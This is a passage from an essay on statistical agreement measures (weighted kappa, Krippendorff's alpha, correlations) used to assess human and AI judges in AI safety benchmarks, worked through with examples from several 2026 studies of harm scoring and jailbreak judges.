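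In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The ratings were "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", "High Potential for Harm" and "Not Relevant". An AI judge used the same graded rubric and worked from the same text and instructions.

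The main alphas are 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus. Both use the nominal distance, which ignores the order of the ratings. Both also include the "Not Relevant" ratings, which can inflate agreement. If two raters find no sign of risk in a conversation, their ratings for the other four aspects automatically match, because the rubric sets them all to "Not Relevant".

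Bentley and colleagues checked for both problems. They recalculated alpha without the automatic ratings and computed an ordinal alpha after removing every item that any rater had called "Not Relevant". The second check accounts for the order of the three remaining levels, but shared "Best Practice" ratings can still dominate it. To measure severity agreement among harmful items, they would also have to remove every item that either side rated as best practice, then test whether the AI judge and the clinicians agree on which of the remaining failures have a high potential for harm.

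## How the choice of weights changes the result on a nine-level severity scale

In the dialogue example above, linear and quadratic weights gave almost the same kappa. The two values can differ much more on a longer scale with more mismatches. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had AI judges score the severity of factual errors on nine levels. Kappa was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights.

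In the study, 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered 10,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and finance. Judges compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. The score is 0 for a correct answer, about 1 for a wrong middle name, 2 for a substantive error that readers would rely on, and 4 for an invented statute.

Two judges from a rotating pool of AI models score each answer, and no model scores its own answers. If the two scores differ by at most one point, the final score is their average. Otherwise, a third judge scores the answer and the final score is the median of the three.

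The kappas come from 60,568 answers that both judges scored. Calls to the second judge failed mostly for small models, so the missing scores aren't a random sample. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers have two scores. The kappas therefore mainly describe agreement about larger models, and Wang warns against comparing the judges' agreement across models.

Wang uses the scores to show that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang measures this with a slope, *b*, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. With each extra point of severity, errors at least that severe become rarer by a factor of 10 to the power *b*, so a low *b* means that severe errors are relatively common. Based on the AI judges' scores, 31 of the 210 pairs of models have similar error rates but clearly different slopes. Wang also finds that larger models tend to have lower slopes.

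### What quadratic weights measure

A disagreement between the two ends of a nine-level scale spans eight steps. It counts 8 times as much as a one-step disagreement under linear weights and 64 times as much under quadratic weights. Van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, writes both versions as one formula:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ l^γ × O(l) / Σ l^γ × E(l)

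O(l) is the share of items on which the judges are l steps apart, and E(l) is the share expected by chance. The power γ is 1 for linear weights and 2 for quadratic ones, and a higher power gives large gaps more influence. Compared with chance, judges with some skill usually avoid large gaps more successfully than small ones, so quadratic kappa is usually higher than linear kappa. Van Oest cites a comparison of 20 published tables, in 19 of which quadratic kappa was higher. Warrens (2012) proved in *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* that this is always so if the judges never differ by more than one step.

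Quadratic kappa also has a close connection to correlation, which takes a few lines to derive. Call the two judges' scores x and y. With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is the average of (x − y)². For any two sets of scores, this average equals

variance of x + variance of y − 2 × covariance + (difference of means)²

Chance agreement assumes that each judge hands out the same scores without regard to the item. The covariance is then zero, and the expected disagreement is the same expression without the covariance term. Weighted kappa is one minus observed over expected disagreement, so

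quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (difference of means)²)

Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, proves a more general version and traces the argument to a 1973 paper by Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen.

If the judges have the same mean and variance, the formula reduces to Pearson's correlation. Otherwise quadratic kappa is closer to zero than the correlation. The earlier pair of judges, who score three responses 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5, have a correlation of 1. Their variances and covariance are all 2/3 and their means differ by 2, so quadratic kappa is (4/3) / (4/3 + 4) = 0.25. If the means are equal but one judge's scores have half the standard deviation of the other's, a perfect correlation gives a quadratic kappa of 0.80.

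Fleiss and Cohen also showed that in large samples quadratic kappa is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. Wang reports a single-judge intraclass correlation of 0.374, the same as the quadratic kappa. With 60,568 answers the two coefficients have to match, so the intraclass correlation adds no evidence beyond the kappa.

Quadratic kappa behaves like a correlation, so a large amount of exact agreement can have no effect on it. In *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) starts with 29 items on a three-level scale and adds items that both raters put on the middle level.

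| Items with both ratings on the middle level | Exact agreement | Kappa | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The first rater uses the lowest and highest levels equally often, so that rater's mean is the middle level. An item that both raters place there adds nothing to the covariance or to the total in the denominator. Harm scores rarely have this symmetry, but agreement near the average score still has little influence on quadratic kappa. In *ERRORQUAKE*, where most answers are correct or slightly wrong, the average is near the bottom of the scale. Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single coefficient.

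### Two explanations for the low kappas

The first of Wang's two reasons for the low kappas is that a nine-level scale has lower chance agreement than a scale with three or five levels. But lower chance agreement raises kappa if observed agreement stays the same. The table shows this for two invented judges who use all levels equally often, agree exactly on half the items and are one step apart on the rest.

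| Levels | Chance agreement | Kappa | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 11% | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Real judges would probably give identical ratings less often on nine levels than on three, which could lower unweighted kappa. In *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) find that quadratic weighted kappa can be expected to rise with the number of levels under a broad range of conditions, while linear weighted kappa is less sensitive. So the nine-level scale doesn't explain why quadratic kappa is only 0.374, and may have raised it.

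A more plausible statistical reason, raised by Vanbelle and colleagues, is that the coefficient drops when the items vary little, as they do in a test set with few severe errors. Suppose each judge's score is the true severity plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. If the true severities have a variance of 1, quadratic kappa is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. If their variance is only 0.25, quadratic kappa for the same judges is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50.

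Three human raters scored 519 of the answers on the same nine levels, and each pair had a quadratic kappa of about 0.65, much higher than the AI judges' 0.374. People can therefore use the scale fairly consistently, but some of the difference may come from the sample. Wang drew the 519 answers from five bands of severity, which probably made them more varied than the full set.

Wang's second reason is that the judges disagree about long answers full of qualifications. This is plausible, and the manual check of the scores described below supports it. Kappa falls if only one judge mistakes caution for error, and rises if both do.

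### Averaging does not remove shared errors

Wang responds to the low kappas by arguing that the analysis averages the two judges' scores, so their disagreement mostly cancels out. The paper reports a reliability of 0.545 for the average. Apart from rounding, this matches the result of applying a standard formula to the single-judge reliability of 0.374, which gives 2 × 0.374 / (1 + 0.374) = 0.544. The formula assumes that the judges' scores are related only because both judges respond to the true severity.

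Each judge's score is the sum of the true severity, an error that both judges share and an error of the judge's own. Averaging two judges halves the variance of their own errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the total variance of a single judge's scores is 1, the judges have 0.374 in common and the other 0.626 is each judge's own error. If a third of the common variance comes from a shared habit, such as penalising caveats, true severity accounts for only 0.249. The average of two judges has a variance of 0.374 + 0.313 = 0.687, and true severity makes up 36 percent of it, compared with 54 percent if the judges shared no error. Adding more judges with the same habit could never raise this share above 67 percent.

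There is good evidence that the AI judges share errors. A human rater checked 340 answers with a score of 2.0 and found that 114 (33.5 percent) deserved a 0 or 0.5. Some were correct answers with many caveats, and others used a synonym or rounded a number differently from the reference.

A pilot tested the final scores, after any averaging or tiebreak, on 100 answers. The published rates imply that the human rater scored 2 answers at 2.5 or higher, while the AI judges scored 11 that high, including the same 2. Nine false alarms therefore remained after averaging. The reported sensitivity of 100 percent at this threshold is based on two answers.

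Wang accepts that the judges inflate the number of severe errors about fivefold, but argues that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the inflation isn't specific to particular models. The manual check covered too few answers to settle this. The share of excessive scores ranged from 15 to 55 percent between models, but with only 20 answers per model, chance alone would produce a range about that wide. There is some reason to expect the inflation to differ between models, since the judges over-scored long answers more often and some models write longer answers than others.

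Averaging also can't help where only one score was available. Nearly all of Phi-3.5-mini's final scores must have come from a single judge, and the same problem seems to affect other small models. Single judges rarely give a 1.5, but averaging a 1 and a 2 produces one. In an earlier run with 4,000 questions, 9.8 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored exactly 1.5, compared with 0.5 percent of Phi's. Averaging apparently moved many of Llama's scores from 2 to 1.5, but not Phi's. Comparing small models with large ones therefore partly means comparing single scores with averages.

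The leave-one-out check that Wang cites in reply doesn't address any of this. It removes each of the 14 tested models in turn and recalculates the correlation between model size and slope. The correlation stays negative and significant every time, so no single tested model is responsible for the result. The 14 correlations average −0.69, which matches the earlier run rather than the final value of −0.56, so Wang probably ran the check on the older data.

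Another check removes judges. The correlation stays negative in all 22 cases but is significant in only 6, so Wang treats the size result as secondary. Even this check can only detect dependence on one judge. If all the judges penalise caveats, the remaining judges will still do so after one is removed.

The main result, that some models with similar error rates have different slopes, holds up better. Wang still finds 28 such pairs among the 15 models for which at least 80 percent of answers have two scores. But the number of pairs depends heavily on how Wang combines the scores. It is 7 using only the first judge's scores, 27 using only the second judge's, 27 using the higher of the two, and 58 using the lower. All of these exceed the minimum of three pairs that Wang set in advance, so they support the claim that such pairs exist, but not any particular count.

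Human scores are better evidence about shared errors. On the 519 answers, ranking 15 models by slope gives nearly the same order with human scores as with AI scores (rank correlation 0.89). But there are only about 35 answers per model. The answers were also chosen using severity bands that presumably came from the AI judges, so the two sets of slopes may not be fully independent.

### One set of ratings and three kappas

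The effect of weights is easiest to see in a very small sample. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems while they are in use, such as rate limits and output filters, on a four-level scale from currently deployable (1) to speculative (4). A second rater independently rated seven of the 20.

The two raters agreed on five of the seven. Ansari rated the other two 1, and the second rater rated them 2. One set of ratings that fits all the published figures is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 for Ansari and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 for the second rater.

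| Weights | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | 1977 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.612 | 0.53 | moderate |
| Linear | 0.286 | 0.776 | 0.63 | substantial |
| Quadratic | 0.286 | 1.102 | 0.74 | substantial |

The observed disagreement is 2/7 in every row because both mismatches are one step, so only the expected disagreement changes. Random pairing would put the raters two steps apart on 16 percent of items, and those gaps count once in the first row, twice in the second and four times in the third. With each row, the raters therefore get more credit for avoiding a kind of disagreement that would have been fairly rare even under random pairing.

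A single rating can change the result about as much as the weights do. If the raters had also agreed on one of the two disputed items, quadratic kappa would have been 0.87 instead of 0.74. If instead the second rater had given the other disputed item a 3, unweighted kappa would have stayed at 0.53, but linear kappa would have been 0.51 and quadratic kappa 0.49, reversing the usual order of the three.

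Ansari handled the choice of weights well. The instructions to the second rater specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, and an appendix gives all three kappas, the raw agreement and a warning about the small sample. The abstract, however, gives only the quadratic kappa of 0.74. Van Oest also recommends choosing the weights before collecting data, because researchers can otherwise pick a lenient scheme to get a higher figure. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* adds that the same verbal labels shouldn't apply to every weighting scheme, since some schemes give higher values for the same ratings. "Substantial" agreement at a quadratic 0.74 is therefore weaker than at an unweighted 0.74.

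### Similar kappas with different disagreements

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the clinical-notes study from the previous section, a clinician regraded 20 facts. The three kappas for these grades are almost the same as for Ansari's ratings: 0.55 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Exact agreement is 70 percent, against 71 percent for Ansari's raters, and again the grades never differ by more than one step.

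Ansari's raters disagreed about whether two mechanisms were ready now or nearly ready. In the clinical study, most of the disagreement was at the most serious level, where the clinician lowered four of the AI models' seven grades. None of the three kappas distinguishes these situations, because each gives a one-step disagreement the same weight anywhere on the scale.

A second test with the same clinician focused on critical grades from a separate AI system, which checks notes for missing facts and raises an alarm when a critical one is absent. The clinician agreed with only 3 of the system's 15 critical grades. After seeing the system's reasoning, the clinician accepted 5 more, mostly because details elsewhere in the consultation made the missing fact more important. Seeing the AI's grade may also have influenced those changes.

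Linear kappa was 0.28 in the second test, but the researchers advise against comparing this with the earlier 0.63 because they deliberately chose many critical facts for the second sample. The counts are more useful here, and show that this clinician would have called most of the critical grades too high on a first reading.

However, the clinician may simply be lenient. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of notes from three commercial AI products, also reports the 20-fact check and discloses that the clinician is an author and wrote the grading rubric. A second clinician, who had no role in the research, later graded 12 other facts. This clinician matched the AI grades on 9 and tended to grade the other 3 as more severe than the AI models did. These small samples don't establish that the AI models over-rate severity in general.

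### Weights based on the cost of a mistake

Both standard schemes give every step on the scale equal importance. On Wang's scale, one point separates a correct answer (0) from one with a wrong middle name (1). One point also separates an answer that could lead to "a modestly wrong conclusion" (1.5) from one that would clearly mislead the reader (2.5). Either set of weights counts these two disagreements equally, although the second is far more important in a safety evaluation.

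Vanbelle and colleagues note that researchers introduced both schemes ad hoc. Quadratic weights have a convenient interpretation as a share of variance, but they don't necessarily describe harm well. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) points out that quadratic weights distort the distances between categories, and that researchers can choose whatever weights the problem requires.

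One solution is to give the levels unequal values. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of how hospital staff treat patients, similarly devises its own weights, on the view that the seriousness of a disagreement depends on where it falls on the scale from positive to negative interactions. It tries several values for the weights to see how much kappa changes.

To calculate how much of the important information a note contains, the clinical-notes study counts a critical fact as 4, a supporting fact as 2 and a peripheral fact as 1. The researchers call these values "an indicative guess" at clinical cost and don't use them for kappa. If we did, confusing critical with supporting would count twice as much as confusing supporting with peripheral. Linear kappa for the 20 facts would then fall from 0.63 to 0.55, because five of the six mismatches involve the critical level.

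Unequal values still treat overrating and underrating severity alike. If the rows and columns of the clinical table are swapped, the clinician calls seven facts critical and the AI models downgrade four of them. The models then miss most of the critical facts instead of overstating the importance of a few others, but every kappa with symmetric weights stays the same.

Weighted kappa can penalize under-rating and over-rating differently, as long as one set of grades serves as the reference. In the last row below, the penalty for under-rating a fact by one step is four times the penalty for over-rating it by one step. The ratio is only an illustration.

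| Weights | Actual grades | Grades swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Linear, with levels valued 4, 2 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Under-rating costs four times as much | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Only the last row separates the two cases, and the difference is small. The swapped grades contain mistakes with larger penalties, but random grading with the same marginals would also be penalized more, and kappa depends on the ratio of the two penalties. The average penalty per fact is easier to interpret. It is 0.60 for the actual grades and 0.90 for the swapped ones, a 50% increase.

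The right ratio depends on what happens after the judge gives a score. If people read every response that the judge calls severe, over-rating a mild response wastes a few minutes. Under-rating a severe one may mean that nobody reads it. Evaluators could ask clinicians how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to catch one more severe case, and use the answer as the ratio. Clinicians may well disagree, so evaluators can calculate the average penalty for several ratios and check whether they would still choose the same judge.

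## Raters who rank harms alike but score them at different levels

If one rater consistently scores harms higher than another, weighted kappa counts the difference as disagreement, whatever the weights, but a correlation does not. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) report a rank correlation of 0.99 but much lower agreement on the ratings themselves in *DisaBench*, a Microsoft test of how language models treat disabled people.

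The test has 175 prompts in twelve categories of harm, such as dangerous advice, pity and stereotyping. Some are hostile requests and others are ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Four raters, whose experience of disability covers mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, first rated the harm of each prompt from 1 to 5. They also graded three kinds of severity as mild, moderate or severe: how urgently someone would have to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. In a separate task, they labelled 525 responses from three models as harmful or safe, with two raters for each response.

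| What the raters scored | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Which disability a prompt concerns | Alpha | 0.86 |
| Harm rating of the prompts, 1 to 5 | Alpha | 0.63 |
| Three severity grades of the prompts | Alpha | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Order of the harm categories | Rank correlation | 0.99 |
| Responses, harmful or safe | Mean kappa | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.72) |

Kim and colleagues call the 0.63 substantial, a label proposed in 1977 for kappas of that size. The alphas for the harm ratings and all three severity grades are below 0.667, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions. Kim and colleagues don't say which distance function they used to calculate alpha.

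The raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so some raters scored much higher than others. The correlation of 0.99 seems to come from the same 1-to-5 ratings, so the alpha of 0.63 is the closest comparison. There is no rank correlation for the severity grades. The correlation can be 0.99 while alpha is 0.63, or even 0.43, because the correlation ignores differences in level and compares averages over whole categories.

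### A steady difference in level

The simplest case is the earlier pair of judges, A and B, where B always scores two points higher than A. Suppose A gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often across a large set of responses.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlations | 1 |
| Exact agreement | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.25 |
| Interval alpha | −0.20 |
| Share scored 3 or higher | A: one third; B: all |

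Alpha is even lower than quadratic kappa because it pools the two raters' scores to calculate the disagreement expected by chance. The squared disagreement is 4 for every response. The expected squared disagreement is 3.33 with pooled scores and 5.33 with kappa's separate marginals, so alpha is 1 − 4 / 3.33 = −0.20.

If a score of 3 or higher counts as harmful, the raters' yes-or-no labels match on only a third of the responses, and kappa for those labels is 0. Subtracting 2 from each of B's scores would make the raters agree perfectly. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that an adjustment like this is possible, but the published harm rates will still differ unless someone makes it.

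In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) argued against using correlation to measure agreement. They used two meters to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out. The correlation between the meters was 0.94, partly because they had chosen people with a wide range of readings. They recommended looking at the differences between paired readings instead. The average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute, but about 95 percent of differences would lie between −80 and +76, too wide a range for clinical use.

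The meters' readings are almost the same on average, but the differences between them vary a lot, whereas raters A and B differ by a large, constant amount. Both pairs have a high correlation, so distinguishing them requires the average difference and its spread.

In practice, two raters' scores rarely differ by a constant amount. One rater may score mild cases higher than the other and severe cases lower. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* includes an example of this with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

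In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 247 people and 23 AI judges scored from 1 to 5 whether 1,580 associations found in AI-written stories, such as one between being Jewish and working in finance, reinforce a harmful stereotype. Google's models rated nearly every kind of association as less harmful than people did, sometimes by about a point, while several OpenAI models were close to the human ratings or slightly above. Subtracting each judge's own average made the model families look much more alike, so the families differed mostly in how high they scored overall.

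The families shared the pattern that remained. Compared with people, the AI judges underrated stereotypes about age, religion, income and immigration, and overrated those about gender. Subtracting a constant can't correct this, because the judges ranked the harms in a different order than people did.

The AI judges also gave a 5 about a third as often as people did (1.7 against 5.2 percent of ratings), mostly choosing 4 instead. This would hardly affect a harm rate that counts scores of 4 or higher, but it would greatly reduce one that counts only 5s.

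### Averages over a category

Averaging scores can hide disagreement about individual items even when raters use the scale at the same level. Suppose two raters score 12 prompts in each of three categories. In the first category, each rater gives six prompts a 1 and six a 3. In the second, the scores are 2 and 4, and in the third, 3 and 5. Within each category, the raters give the same score to only six of the 12 prompts, the number expected by chance.

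Both raters' category averages are 2, 3 and 4, so the correlation between the averages is 1. Across the 36 individual prompts, exact agreement is 50 percent, and the Pearson correlation and quadratic kappa are both 0.40. Within a category, the raters don't agree at all on which prompts are worse.

The averages match exactly because each rater splits the scores evenly. If the split were random, the correlation between two raters' averages would be roughly

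V / (V + W / n)

where V is the variance between categories, W is the variance of each rater's scores within a category, and n is the number of prompts per category. Here V is 0.67 and W is 1. The correlation is about 0.89 with 12 prompts per category and 0.99 with 100, while the correlation for individual prompts stays at 0.40. A larger test can therefore bring agreement on averages close to 1 without any improvement in the raters.

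Averaging ratings by model can also hide disagreement on individual samples. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and AI judges rated 300 samples of model behaviour. For guardedness, the correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.60 on individual samples and 0.78 on the models' averages. Averaging helped less with deference, where the correlation was 0.14 on individual samples and agreement on the models' averages was still poor. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a more extreme case from research on conversational systems, in which the rank correlation across systems was 1 but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure.

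*DisaBench* has about 15 prompts per category. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.99 between averages of 15 prompts implies a correlation of about 0.87 on individual prompts. So averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.63. Differences in level could explain the rest. The raters' medians range from 2 to 4, which may well be enough to lower an interval alpha from 0.87 to about 0.63.

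A rank correlation of 0.99 means that two orderings are nearly identical. With twelve categories, swapping one pair of neighbours in an ordering gives a correlation of 0.993 with the original, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.986. Yet Kim and colleagues report that each rater's highest-rated categories match that rater's own experience of disability. If raters with different experiences had put different categories at the top, their orderings could hardly correlate at 0.99. Kim and colleagues don't specify which orderings they compared. Comparing each rater with the average of all four, for instance, would usually give a higher figure than comparing raters with each other.

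### Disputed responses and the harm rate

The raters had to label each of the 525 responses either harmful or safe, so a difference in level could lead to opposite labels. Both raters called 67 responses harmful and 315 safe, and they disagreed on the other 143. They therefore agreed on 73 percent, compared with about 61 percent expected by chance.

A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed responses and called 57 of them (40 percent) harmful. That is more than twice the rate among the agreed responses, so leaving out the disputed ones lowers the overall harm rate from 23.6 percent (124 of 525) to 17.5 percent (67 of 382).

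The rate would be 12.8 percent if a response counted as harmful only when both original raters judged it harmful, and 40 percent if one such judgment were enough. The fifth rater had experience testing AI models for failures but no lived experience of disability. This rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose experience matched the category, so another adjudicator might have produced a noticeably higher rate.

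The raters agreed more about the categories than about the models' responses. Prompts about erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant) had one of the highest average harm ratings, 4.55 out of 5. But when the raters judged the models' responses to these prompts, kappa was only 0.18, and for pity it was 0.09.

### Agreement on the order of models

For some decisions, knowing how the models rank is enough. A school choosing between three chatbots may only need to know which is least harmful. *DisaBench* ranks the models in the same order with and without the disputed responses.

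| Labels | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok-3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed only | 25.8% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| After adjudication | 32.0% | 22.9% | 16.0% |

This supports the ranking, but the rows aren't independent, because the second includes all the agreed labels from the first. After adjudication, Llama has 16 more harmful responses than Grok, and Grok has 12 more than Phi, which are small gaps compared with 143 disputes. The ratio of Llama's harm rate to Phi's also falls, from 2.6 on the agreed labels to 2 after adjudication.

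In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found a similar result with AI judges. They put 346 dangerous questions to five open models, with and without reference documents, and had three safety classifiers label the 6,920 responses. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. (The paper's overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 also includes labels for whether the answers were accurate, so it doesn't measure agreement about safety alone.) Even so, the trends across models and conditions were broadly consistent between judges, though the researchers base this on a chart and don't calculate a rank correlation.

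The same judges rank kinds of harm differently. The paper gives each judge's flag rate for 20 kinds of harm. The rank correlations we calculated from these rates are 0.59 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, 0.36 between ShieldGemma and WildGuard, and 0.14 between LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. For example, ShieldGemma flagged 33 percent of responses about chemical weapons and 0.8 percent of those about financial crimes, while LlamaGuard flagged the two at nearly the same rate (16 and 17 percent). One likely reason is that ShieldGemma checks responses against four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content), none of which clearly covers financial crime.

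A developer could therefore use any of the three judges to see whether adding documents makes a model less safe, but the judges would disagree about which harms to fix first. *DisaBench*'s raters agreed closely on the order of harm categories, so agreement on one kind of ranking isn't evidence of agreement on another.

Models with similar scores are the most likely to change rank when the judge changes. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well AI models for robots understand physical risks, used GPT-5 as the judge and then rescored five models with two other judges. No score changed by more than 1.5 points. But the model EmbodiSafety-4B fell from second to fourth in one part of the test when Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced GPT-5, because three models had been within 1.9 points of each other.

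*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety test, used two AI judges in four different ways to score 12 models, and the most and least vulnerable models were the same each time. On one part of the test, the average rate of successful attacks was 33.1 percent when GPT-5 nano judged alone and 24.0 percent when Qwen3-235B did. On the other part, the rates were 21.4 and 23.3 percent, so GPT-5 nano went from being the stricter judge to the more lenient one. A correction for leniency calculated on one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another.

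### Thresholds, harm rates and comparisons between papers

Psychologists distinguish consistency, which is agreement on order, from absolute agreement, which also requires scores at the same level. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the most and least attractive faces from a set, but picking all the faces above a preset score requires absolute agreement. An intraclass correlation can measure either. For raters A and B, it is 1 for consistency and 0.25 for absolute agreement, so a paper that reports an intraclass correlation should state which version it used.

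Safety evaluations often need absolute agreement. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and kept the definition of harm the same in all of them. The judge used each version to label the same set of responses from six models to 400 harmful requests. The table shows the harm rates for two of the versions.

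| Model | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both columns put the models in the same order, so every rank correlation is 1. But if a company released only models with a harm rate below 10 percent, five would pass under the lenient version and two under the strict one. The choice of version would also change what the public learns about DeepSeek V3, which responds harmfully to about one request in eight under the lenient version and more than one in three under the strict one.

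Comparisons between papers can be wrong even when each paper's ranking is right. DeepSeek's harm rate is more than twice Kimi's with either version. But if one paper tested DeepSeek with the lenient version and another tested Kimi with the strict one, DeepSeek would appear safer, with a harm rate of 13.3 percent against Kimi's 17.5 percent.

No single correction would fix this, because the strict version adds 24 percentage points to DeepSeek's rate, 2 to GPT-4.1's and none to MiniMax's. The wording changed the harm rate by up to 40 points for requests involving copyrighted material, and by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version is most accurate.

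Across all 12 versions, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so two versions disagreed on the order of fewer than one pair on average. DeepSeek reliably ranked worst and MiniMax best, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often depended on the wording. When Zhang also varied the judge model, the average tau fell to 0.74.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, similarly found that the graders' severity mattered when people used the scores as absolute values. It couldn't show that severity affected which graders came out best in a comparison.

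A judge's leniency can also distort the ranking if it varies with the model under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two systems that both respond harmfully to half of all attacks. The judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet it reports a harm rate of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second, so more of the judge's errors on the second system are false alarms.

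Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case of uneven errors. An earlier study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, used one judge based on fixed rules and another based on GPT-4. Both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Because the judges shared this error, comparing their rankings might not have revealed it.

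## Jailbreak judges that agree with each other and are wrong

Safety judges that make the same mistakes can agree closely and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four established judges, including the HarmBench judge and JailJudge, with human labels on responses to jailbreaks.

The responses came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3, all open models. Each model received harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, both directly and through several jailbreak methods. These methods often produce distorted text unlike anything in a judge's training data. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with the request), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses (22 percent) were harmful and 5,205 (78 percent) were harmless, though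 the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

To compare the judges, the researchers drew a balanced set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every combination of model and method. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate on such a set, and kappa with the human labels equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51, 54 and 59 percent, or kappas of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.18. Accuracy varied with the model under test. On responses to requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45 percent for Llama to 58 percent for the larger Gemma.

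A different cutoff wouldn't have helped much. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a cutoff, and guessing gives 0.50. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the jailbreak method. The judges' scores also had no clear relationship with the humans' 1-to-5 scores, even after the researchers averaged the judges' scores.

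### A sample chosen by another judge

People labeled only the responses that another AI judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so these results don't mean that the judges are close to guessing on all responses. The researchers screened all the responses with StrongREJECT first because most jailbreak attempts fail, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

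StrongREJECT flagged every response in the balanced set, so its own verdicts would be exactly 50 percent accurate there, however good it is, and so would those of any judge that always agrees with it. An accuracy near 50 percent could therefore come from judges that repeat StrongREJECT's verdicts, including its mistakes, as well as from judges that guess. The low AUROCs are better evidence of a real weakness, but the filter affects them too.

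In a hypothetical set of 10,000 responses, 8,000 are plain refusals, 1,000 are harmful, and 1,000 look harmful but aren't. A judge gives every refusal the lowest score and scores the other 2,000 at random, so it flags half of the harmful responses and half of the lookalikes.

| | All 10,000 responses | The 2,000 that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.50 |

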